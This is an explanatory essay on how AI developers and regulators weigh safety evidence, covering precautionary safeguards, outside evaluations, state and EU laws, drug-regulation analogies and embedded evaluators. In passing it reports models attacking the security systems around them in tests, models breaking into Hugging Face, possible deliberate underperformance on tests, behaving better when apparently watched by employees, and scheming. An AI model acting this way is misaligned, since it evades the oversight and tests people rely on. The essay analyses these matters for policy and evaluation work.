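In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 protections, although it had not determined that the model had crossed the weapons capability threshold that requires them. It applied them because, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out. OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. According to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the company treated the product as having High biological and chemical capability and activated the matching safeguards, although it lacked definitive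 evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

A company that adds safeguards unless it can rule out danger reverses the usual burden of proof. It adds them even at a low probability of danger, whereas a company that waited for proof of danger would add them only at a high probability.

The running example shows why this can be sensible. After the first model passes, its probability of being dangerous is 2.4 percent, which is above the 1.4 percent at which a restricted release becomes better than a full one, so the developer should still add safeguards. If its specificity stayed the same, the test would need a sensitivity above 88 percent before a pass could justify leaving them out.

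The threshold is low because legitimate users lose only 1 unit from these safeguards. If they lost 3 units, the threshold would be 4.1 percent, and the developer should release the model without the safeguards. Companies that say they "cannot rule out" a danger rarely state how low its probability would have to be for them to rule it out, so outsiders can't tell how cautious these companies are.

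The phrase also covers only half of the decision, because a developer needs a second limit above which even a restricted release is too risky. In the example, where a dangerous model with safeguards still causes 30 units of harm, that limit is 11.8 percent. If the safeguards were weaker and left 60 units, the limit would fall to about 6 percent. So once a company has decided to treat a model as dangerous, it gains more from testing the safeguards than from proving that the model is dangerous.

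Capability tests are becoming less able to justify omitting safeguards for frontier models. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A test that can no longer lead a company to omit safeguards has little value for deciding whether to use them, although it may still show that stronger ones are necessary.

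Verdicts can also have more than two grades, like the one Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 on biology in September 2026, when it also expanded the model's safeguards. Anthropic's policy separates help with known weapons from help with new ones, which would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. For help with new weapons, the company plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models.

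### OpenAI's first Critical model

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, which fall under the strictest part of the company's framework. On September 1, it concluded that the model did have them. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.

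Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra also did well on that test, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it covers only a few systems rather than "many". OpenAI evidently made the cautious choice not to wait for a complete demonstration.

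It is less clear how closely OpenAI followed its framework's rule for the next step, which is to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, much of it prompted by the break-in at Hugging Face, and a longer hold on the largest planned run. The company also promised to revise the framework. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, however, and restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

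The September announcement names two dangers that the safeguards must address, malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself, and gives evidence on both. For example, in tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But the announcement does not state how much remaining risk is acceptable, so readers can't check whether the evidence was sufficient.

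According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". That rule applied to the risk left after safeguards, so whether it blocked a model with Astra's abilities would have depended on how the company rated the safeguards.

### A test that changed a safeguard

Outside testers influenced a later version of the same model. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants that had the same underlying model but different protections.

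In one test, SecureBio measured whether the model would help someone evade the screening that companies making DNA to order use to catch dangerous sequences. The model can refuse such requests itself, and OpenAI also uses separate classifiers that can block the exchange. With the classifiers switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent of the requests in this test, while earlier models had refused all of them.

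SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request with the classifiers off, and released the model on November 17.

Throughout testing, classifiers blocked all the requests to every variant with production safeguards, so the public would not have received a model that freely helped with this task. But the second layer of protection was missing, which matters if an attacker gets past the classifiers or OpenAI disables them for a trusted user.

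Suppose 1 request in 100 gets past the classifiers. The early variant would then help with about 98 of every 10,000 requests. The updated variant would help with none if it refused those requests as reliably as it did in the test. It might not, since a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers could also get past the model's refusals. SecureBio used the same test to find the weakness and to confirm the repair, so the second result is weaker evidence about differently worded requests.

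The tests were therefore useful even though they did not stop the release, because they let OpenAI improve the product with little apparent delay. They depended on access that ordinary users do not have, since a tester who saw only the production version would have found nothing wrong.

### Do companies act on outside findings?

SecureBio's case appears unusually easy for outsiders to follow. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined how often companies publicly respond to such findings. It covered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

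The researchers narrowed these down to 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that could indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86 percent), they found no specific and proportionate response publicly documented by the company.

They counted a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. Under this strict definition, SecureBio's own account of OpenAI's repair would not count unless OpenAI also published the change and attributed it to SecureBio's finding.

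The 86 percent may therefore include findings that companies fixed quietly, already knew about, or concluded were wrong, so it is not the share they ignored. The remaining 25 findings, or 14 percent, set only a lower limit on how often companies acted. Companies acted on 14 percent of the findings if they documented every repair in this way, and on about 70 percent if they documented one in five.

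How much an outsider can infer from a company's silence about a problem depends on how often companies announce their fixes. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company fixed the problem. If companies announce one fix in five, silence lowers that probability to 44 percent. If they announce nine in ten, silence lowers it to 9 percent.

This ambiguity does little to excuse companies, because they could easily publish a short reply to each serious finding, including those they dispute. A user or regulator deciding whether to trust a model can't rely on repairs that nobody has described. Even if a company documented its response, checking whether the repair worked would require a second test like SecureBio's.

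Governments seldom acted on adverse findings. The Belfer Center found documented effects on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of these cases involved binding action. After comparing AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, the center recommends formal procedures for access, company responses, repairs, verification and follow-up. If companies had to reply to every serious finding, a missing reply would itself be evidence of a problem.

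## How regulators demand and weigh safety evidence

Laws in the European Union and the United States require the largest AI developers to assess their models' risks, write their own rules for handling the results, and disclose some of what they find. No government agency has to examine the evidence and approve a new model before it is released, as one does for new drugs in most countries. The laws differ mainly in whether anyone outside the companies checks their work.

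### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce large-scale risks. A voluntary code of practice describes how to do this. Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies that sign the code are presumed to comply with the Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The office can therefore check a company's claims, but the company still largely defines which risks are acceptable.

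California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its central section, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. By the time the developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "a very light-touch approach".

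The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same requirements and takes effect in January 2027. It explicitly lets the attorney general seek penalties from a company that breaks its own framework. It also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

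Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks. The auditor does not have to decide whether the models are safe, so a developer whose framework tolerated a 10 percent probability of danger could pass the audit by following it.

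At the federal level, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors will therefore be hired up to a month before the standards they need are in place, and they have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

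| Rule | Does a government approve releases? | Who checks the company? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | The AI Office can investigate and request changes |
| California SB 53 | No | The state receives documents and can seek penalties |
| New York RAISE Act | No | The state receives documents and can seek penalties, including for breaking the company's own framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | A private auditor checks compliance, and the state receives a redacted report |
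| White House accord | No | An auditor the company hires |

The three states define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. None of them sets an acceptable probability for such an incident. The penalties are also small. They apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, and the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of any such developer's annual revenue.

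The Carnegie Endowment describes California's approach as "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents this as a way to gather evidence for later policies while avoiding rules that may soon be out of date. That is a reasonable aim for a first law, but without audits California will have trouble verifying what companies disclose.

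### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is poor. Under the state laws, a developer can release a model once it has published the required documents, and the state has to show that the developer broke a rule. A drug company, by contrast, can't sell a drug without presenting evidence. The developer in the running example can release its first model untested if the regulator must prove danger, but not if the developer must prove safety.

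The standard of proof matters just as much. Civil courts often ask which side is more likely to be right. By that standard, a regulator could not block the first model even after it failed its test, because the probability that it is dangerous would be 47 percent. Moving the burden to the developer would change nothing, since the developer could show that the model was probably acceptable. A threshold of 50 percent makes sense only if releasing a dangerous model is no worse than holding back an acceptable one. If it is 20 times as bad, the developer should have to show that the probability of danger is below 4.8 percent.

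*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, such as that the developer has considered all the important threats and that its testers have brought out the model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. If regulators blocked every model with an unjustified assumption, they might block nearly all frontier models, so they would have to decide which unjustified assumptions to tolerate.

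Some of these assumptions are easy to mistake for technical details. When OpenAI tested the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes, treating the model as able but unwilling to do the task. This makes the company less likely to miss a dangerous ability but more likely to raise a false alarm. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible, but objects that OpenAI has no obligation to present it as a choice. Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgments, and that each company explain its decision at each one. The Office could then compare companies, but it would still need its own standard to reject a bad explanation.

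### How much testing a regulator may require

EU law limits how much evidence a regulator can demand. Under the principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply these conditions to AI tests in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the AI Office, which held workshops on the question, but they write in a personal capacity.

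A test is suitable if it provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria:

- realistic: the test resembles real conditions
- sensitive: it can detect meaningful changes in performance, unlike a test on which every model gets full marks
- specific: it measures something relevant to the particular risk
- rigorous: it follows the standards of measurement science

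"Sensitive" and "specific" have looser meanings here than sensitivity and specificity, and neither refers to an error rate.

A test is necessary if no other test provides as much information at a lower burden. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time, and intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model. Balance requires that this burden not clearly outweigh the information. A regulator can demand more when a model seems riskier, and should consider the size of the company. The regulator can also consider whether the company created its own difficulties, for example by leaving too little time for testing.

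Mougan and colleagues recommend testing in tiers. The developer starts with a test that needs few resources. If the model clearly can't do even simplified tasks, it probably can't do the real ones. If the result is unclear or worrying, the developer moves on to more demanding tests until it is confident enough in its estimate of the risk.

Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software.

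| Test | What the model has to do | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit planted flaws after being shown the relevant code | Low |
| BountyBench | Complete a wider range of tasks, in conditions closer to an expert's work | Several systems to set up and more computing |
| CyberGym | Find and exploit flaws in a larger and more varied set of software | Apparently the highest |

Each of the three methods is the cheapest way to get some level of information, so none is redundant. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval by default and one of the others if there were signs of higher risk.

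Suppose, for illustration, that 98 percent of dangerous models and 40 percent of acceptable ones succeed on the cheap test. If the first model in the running example does not succeed, its probability of being dangerous falls from 10 to 0.4 percent, and the developer can stop testing. About 54 percent of such models would avoid the expensive tests. But if half of dangerous models recognized the cheap test and underperformed on purpose, the probability would fall only to 8.6 percent, and the developer would be wrong to stop. Cheap tests also rule out few of the strongest models, which can already do simplified tasks. OpenAI's Astra, which scored perfectly on a public test of exploiting known flaws, would have gone straight to the next tier.

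The paper leaves the hardest decisions to judgment, namely how much information to require at minimum, when two tests are equally informative, and how much burden a given amount of information justifies. Mougan and colleagues call for research on all three, but research alone won't settle the last one. A regulator could make progress by asking, as in a value-of-information analysis, whether any possible test result would change the decision to release the model or the choice of safeguards.

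### How drug regulators handle imperfect evidence

Since 1962, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required companies to prove that their drugs work. For decades, it usually expected two successful randomized trials. Trials are conventionally designed to give a drug that does nothing at most a 2.5 percent chance of appearing beneficial, so its chance of succeeding in two independent trials is at most 1 in 1,600. Companies usually make their trials large enough to detect a real benefit 80 or 90 percent of the time.

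Suppose an AI safety test had similar error rates, so that 2.5 percent of dangerous models and 80 percent of acceptable ones passed. Passing it once would lower the first model's probability of being dangerous from 10 to 0.35 percent, low enough for release at a loss ratio of 100. Passing two such tests, if they were independent, would lower it to about 0.01 percent, low enough even at a ratio of 1,000.

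The FDA has recently become more flexible. Since 1997, the law has allowed it to accept one trial plus confirming evidence, and in February 2026 its leaders announced that this would be the default. A useless drug now has a 1 in 40 chance of getting past the trial requirement, though the confirming evidence should stop some of these drugs. In January 2026, the agency also published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which let a company combine a trial with earlier evidence by using a prior. The company has to justify the prior and define success in advance.

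A single error rate for all diseases is hard to defend. In 2019, the economists Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat used data on the burden of 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States to calculate what chance of approving a useless drug would minimize expected harm to patients with each disease. For pancreatic cancer, it was 24 to 28 percent, about ten times the conventional 2.5 percent, because patients with a fatal disease and no good treatment lose little by trying a useless drug and a great deal if they can't get one that works. For prostate cancer, it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, so the usual standard was slightly too lenient.

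By the same reasoning, AI regulators would accept different error rates for different hazards. A test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons should miss far fewer dangerous models than a test for copyright violations, even if it raises many more false alarms. The exact rates would depend on disputed estimates of harm, but using one rate for every hazard also implies estimates of harm.

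A successful trial doesn't guarantee approval. The FDA also weighs a drug's benefits against its side effects, considering how serious the disease is and what other treatments exist. It may approve a toxic cancer drug but reject a headache pill with the same side effects. The frameworks that the American states require cover only catastrophic risk, so companies don't have to show that a model's benefits justify its risks.

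The FDA can also approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumor, and require the company to confirm later that patients benefit. It approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Congress now lets the FDA require the confirming trial to be under way before approval. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to start a confirming study before a wider release.

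### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The 2.5 percent error rate comes from the design of a drug trial. Because trials assign patients to treatment at random, statisticians can calculate how often a useless drug would seem to work. No comparable calculation gives the probability that a dangerous AI model will pass a test, so evaluators have to measure it with positive controls.

Drug trials also mainly look for a benefit that many patients should experience, while an AI developer has to show that a rare harm won't happen. Drug trials are poor at ruling out rare harms. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of 3,000 patients has could still affect 1 in 1,000. Drug agencies therefore depend on doctors to report problems after approval. Each case usually harms one patient, but if an AI model contributes to a catastrophe, the first report could come too late.

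Developers can also change a model or its safeguards every few weeks, whereas a drug stays the same for years. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that an evaluation should apply only to the version and use that the evaluators examined. Taken strictly, this would require new tests after every update. To avoid that, a regulator would have to define which changes are small enough for the old results to count. Meanwhile, attackers would keep looking for new ways around the safeguards.

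### When the applicant chooses the tests

Drug companies run their own trials, but they usually agree on the design with the FDA and must submit their data. AI developers generally choose which tests to run, which version to test and which results to publish. The published results can therefore be misleading even if each one is accurate.

Suppose a developer can run several independent tests, each as accurate as the one in the running example, and publishes one passing result if it gets any.

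| Number of tests tried | Actual probability of danger after one published pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 percent |
| 2 | 3.9 percent |
| 3 | 5.1 percent |
| 5 | 7.0 percent |

A regulator that saw only the pass would calculate 2.4 percent in every case. With three or more tests, the true figure is above the decision threshold, so the regulator would be wrong to accept the model.

A developer can gain an advantage by choosing when to stop gathering evidence, even if it hides nothing. The economists Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani (2019) modeled a company that pays for research to persuade a regulator to approve a product. Evidence arrives gradually, and both sides see all of it. If the company decides when to stop, it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough for approval.

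Suppose, in the running example, that testing is almost free, each result shifts the probability only slightly, and the regulator accepts any model once its probability of danger falls to 4.8 percent. If the developer kept testing a thousand models like the first, it would eventually get approval for all 900 acceptable ones and 45 of the 100 dangerous ones. The expected loss would be 4.5 units per model, the same as if the regulator had held back every model without testing, so the developer would get all the benefit of the evidence.

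If the regulator committed in advance to a limit of 1 percent, only about 9 dangerous models would get through and the loss would fall to about 0.9 units. But when research is expensive, a strict standard can lead a company to abandon a good product. Henry and Ottaviani therefore find that the regulator should commit to a somewhat lower standard than it would later be tempted to insist on. If research is costly enough, letting the company decide when to stop can even be best for society. That exception seems unlikely to cover a possible catastrophe, where the harm is large compared with the cost of testing.

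### Registering tests and reporting every result

In medicine, selective reporting can greatly distort the evidence. Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA with what medical journals published about them. In the journals, 94 percent of the trials appeared successful, compared with 51 percent in the FDA's analysis, which included the unpublished trials.

Preregistration requires researchers to state publicly what they will measure and how before they see the results, which makes it harder to pick favorable outcomes afterwards. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute. Of the 30 published before registration became standard in 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

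An AI developer could register its main tests, the number of attempts and the cut-off scores before finishing a model. It should still let red-teamers explore freely, but label those findings separately. But AI tests are quick, so a developer can try one overnight and register it only if the model passes, whereas a drug company can't secretly run a three-year trial before registering it. Preregistration therefore needs an outsider to run the test, or questions the developer hasn't seen.

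Full reporting catches some problems that preregistration misses. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes common reporting principles for developers, governments and independent researchers, so that readers can compare their results. A regulator with a complete list of a company's tests could correct for repeated attempts, but it would have to trust the list unless an auditor could check it against the company's computing records.

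If the regulator keeps its test questions secret, a developer can't train a model to pass them. This protection gradually weakens with use, because the questions have to be given to the model, and a company that runs the test on its own servers could record them. Resubmission also makes a dangerous model more likely to pass. A model with a 20 percent chance of passing each fresh set of questions has a 67 percent chance of passing at least one of five. The regulator should limit the number of attempts or count all of them when judging the model.

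### Evaluators inside the companies

None of these remedies shows whether a company does what it claims once a model is in use. Embedded evaluators could check this by working inside the company, with about the same access to systems, staff and documents as its own safety researchers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

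The approach has been tried twice at AI companies. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

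In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want such evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Companies could redact sensitive information but not unfavorable findings, and would have to publish their response. The Belfer Center found that companies stayed silent after most adverse findings, and requiring a response would address that. Apollo Research argues that outsiders should also examine a model's training, because tests of the finished model may not reveal scheming. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it hopes to do such work, but training records could contain warning signs that those tests would miss.

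Critics doubt that embedded evaluators would stay independent. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because evaluators who share an office with employees may come to see them as friends. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, objects to letting a company redact anything. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators currently depend on the goodwill of a few companies, which decide whom to admit, what to show them and often what to pay them. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI prior access, only days before promising to admit embedded evaluators.

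Funding is probably the easiest of these problems to solve. Companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators could also rotate between companies so that they don't grow too close to any one of them. Some redaction of their reports is unavoidable, because instructions for defeating a company's safeguards would help attackers, but a regulator could read the full version.

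Finding enough qualified people may be harder. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that traditional auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. A California law passed in September 2026 lets the state certify qualified evaluators but does not require developers to use them. A bill in Congress would require licensed evaluators to assess large developers every six months, which would take many more qualified people.

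A clean audit proves less when auditors are too few or too friendly. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a company is breaking its own safety rules, and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If they would find and report a violation 90 percent of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to about 4 percent. If they would do so at most half the time, a clean report lowers it only to about 18 percent.

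Models may also behave differently around evaluators. In August 2026, the research group Transluce reported that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. The effect was small on average, but an evaluator with an employee's account could see better behavior than the public does. Embedded evaluators should therefore examine records of ordinary use as well as their own conversations with the model.
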